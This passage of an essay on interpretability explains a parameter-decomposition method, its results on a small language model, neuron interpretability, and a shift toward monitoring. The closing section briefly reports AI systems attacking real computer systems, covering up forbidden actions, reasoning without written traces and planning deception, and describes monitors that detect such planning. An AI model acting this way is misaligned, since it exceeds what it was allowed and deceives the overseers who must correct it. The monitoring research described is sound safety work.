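For the input (1, 1), P gives (4, 4) and Q gives (0, 0), so removing Q makes no difference. For the input (1, −1), P gives (0, 0) and Q gives (2, −2), so removing P makes no difference. We could instead split the matrix by columns, with one piece giving (3a, a) and the other (b, 3b), but then both pieces would matter for both inputs. If the network mostly receives inputs like these two, P and Q are the better division.

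Bushnaq and colleagues want the pieces to have four properties:

1. They are *parameter-faithful*, meaning that they add up to the original weights.
2. They are *minimal*, meaning that as few as possible matter for any one input.
3. They are *mechanistically faithful*, meaning that the output stays the same whichever of the unneeded pieces someone removes, wholly or partly and in any combination.
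4. They are *simple*, meaning that each does as little as possible. A rank-one piece can still combine two unrelated jobs, so the method adds a penalty for pieces that matter often.

The example shows why the third property has to cover every combination. Suppose the network also receives the input (1, 0). The correct output is (3, 1), and both P and Q contribute to it. If we add a piece R that turns (a, b) into (3a, a), and a piece −R that cancels it, the four pieces still add up to the original matrix. But R alone now gives the correct output for (1, 0), so only one piece seems to matter.

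| Pieces left in place | Output for the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| R | (3, 1) |
| P, Q, R and −R | (3, 1) |
| P and R | (5, 3) |
| P, Q and R | (6, 2) |

A faulty decomposition can pass a test that removes all the unneeded pieces together, but fail when some of them are left in. Without the stricter test, a method could invent a special piece for every input and produce a list of memorised answers that explained nothing about the network.

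Training uses another network to estimate how much each piece matters for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lower the score, the more the piece can shrink, from not at all at 1 to any amount at 0. There are too many combinations of these amounts to try them all, so the method tries some at random. It also searches for especially bad combinations by adjusting the amounts step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. Training then changes the pieces so that even these combinations cause smaller errors.

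### Results for a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They allowed the decomposition up to 38,912 pieces, and it used 9,972. On average, only 205 pieces, about 2% of those in use, mattered for a given token. This is stronger evidence that the model uses its parts selectively than the figure of 64 features from an autoencoder, because the method favors using few pieces but doesn't fix the number in advance.

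The small set of pieces reproduces the model only roughly. The next table gives the average error in predicting the next token.

| Version of the model | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces | 2.72 |
| Unneeded pieces shrunk by random amounts | 2.84 |
| Only pieces with some estimated importance | 2.94 |

The gap between 2.71 and 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

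Removing supposedly unneeded pieces in the worst combinations does much more damage and can ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's, on a scale where 0 means no change. The figure was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320.

Bushnaq and colleagues would like the pieces to withstand a longer search, but they don't think a good decomposition has to survive every combination of removals. Suppose 100 idle pieces each change some quantity by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards, so that together they have no effect. Removing only the downward half raises the quantity by 0.5. This resembles Simon's weak links, which aren't zero but can be ignored for most purposes. The pieces are therefore separable for ordinary changes but not for every possible one, and Bushnaq and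 colleagues say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

The method did avoid feature splitting. When the number of available pieces ranged from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by the measure used in this test. By comparison, transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but imitate what a layer does, used nearly all their available features, however many there were.

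Some of the pieces span several of the parts that engineers chose. One of the model's attention heads mostly attends to the previous token, much like the one in the induction circuit. But two of the pieces act together in several heads of the same layer to direct attention to recent tokens. Removing one of the two greatly reduced this attention, while removing other pieces of the same kind had little effect. For this behaviour, the two pieces seem to be better parts than any single head.

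Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, which comes closest to a test of causal modularity. They took a piece that helped to complete emoticons after a colon, changed its output so that the model would continue with the letter "o", and measured how much the model's other predictions changed. Editing one piece leaves the other pieces unchanged by construction, so the test is whether the edit changes only the behaviour that researchers associate with that piece. The edit made "o" more likely but had some side effects. Training a small addition to the model on 947 examples gave a better balance between making "o" more likely and limiting side effects. With only ten examples, training did better than the hand edit on the text around the emoticons but not on text in general. They deliberately chose an easy case, since the model seemed to have only a few pieces for this task.

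### Does decomposition require selective use?

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. If it did, they write, it would not be modular, and "Without modularity, networks simply couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units." By modularity they mean that distinct parts do different things on different inputs. This is selective use of parts, not causal modularity.

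Taken literally, the claim is false. One counterexample is an adding machine whose wheels all turn in every long sum. Another is in Bushnaq and colleagues' own results, where the two pieces that direct attention to recent tokens matter for 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. The researchers could still identify both pieces and describe what they do together.

The claim is much more plausible if it concerns what their method can find. Suppose the inputs to the two-by-two matrix were all mixtures like (1, 0.3). Then P and Q would both matter for every input, and so would the two column pieces, so counting the pieces that matter would not favor either division. The matrix would still divide into pieces that a researcher could change separately, but the researcher would need another way to choose among the divisions. Perhaps the two attention pieces were easier to identify because most of the others in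 their layer matter only some of the time.

### Neurons as parts

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field gave up on interpreting neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but that 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data. He blames the earlier failures mainly on design flaws and weak tools, and proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training a second network to untangle them.

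*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to this work, summarises another Goodfire result about language models that send each token to only some of their neurons. Removing the weakest 92% of the neurons' activations raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. This is further evidence for selective use that doesn't depend on training an autoencoder.

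If Cammarata is right that most neurons have a job people can understand, this also matters for causal modularity, because the units that researchers can change separately would be meaningful parts. Researchers would still have to work out how very large numbers of these units interact.

### From complete explanation to monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team long had the most ambitious version of this goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes it as fully understanding networks by dividing them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact to produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026 he announced that the team now prioritises work that could improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

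Part of the reason is that a complete account of a network's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. But much of Lindsey's argument is about urgency. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was representing internally when it acted. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. These would be good reasons to change priorities even if networks decomposed well.

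The newer work doesn't require a full decomposition. For instance, without identifying every component involved, researchers can translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text and discover that the model is planning to deceive someone. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors for its deployed models on such tools, although Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.
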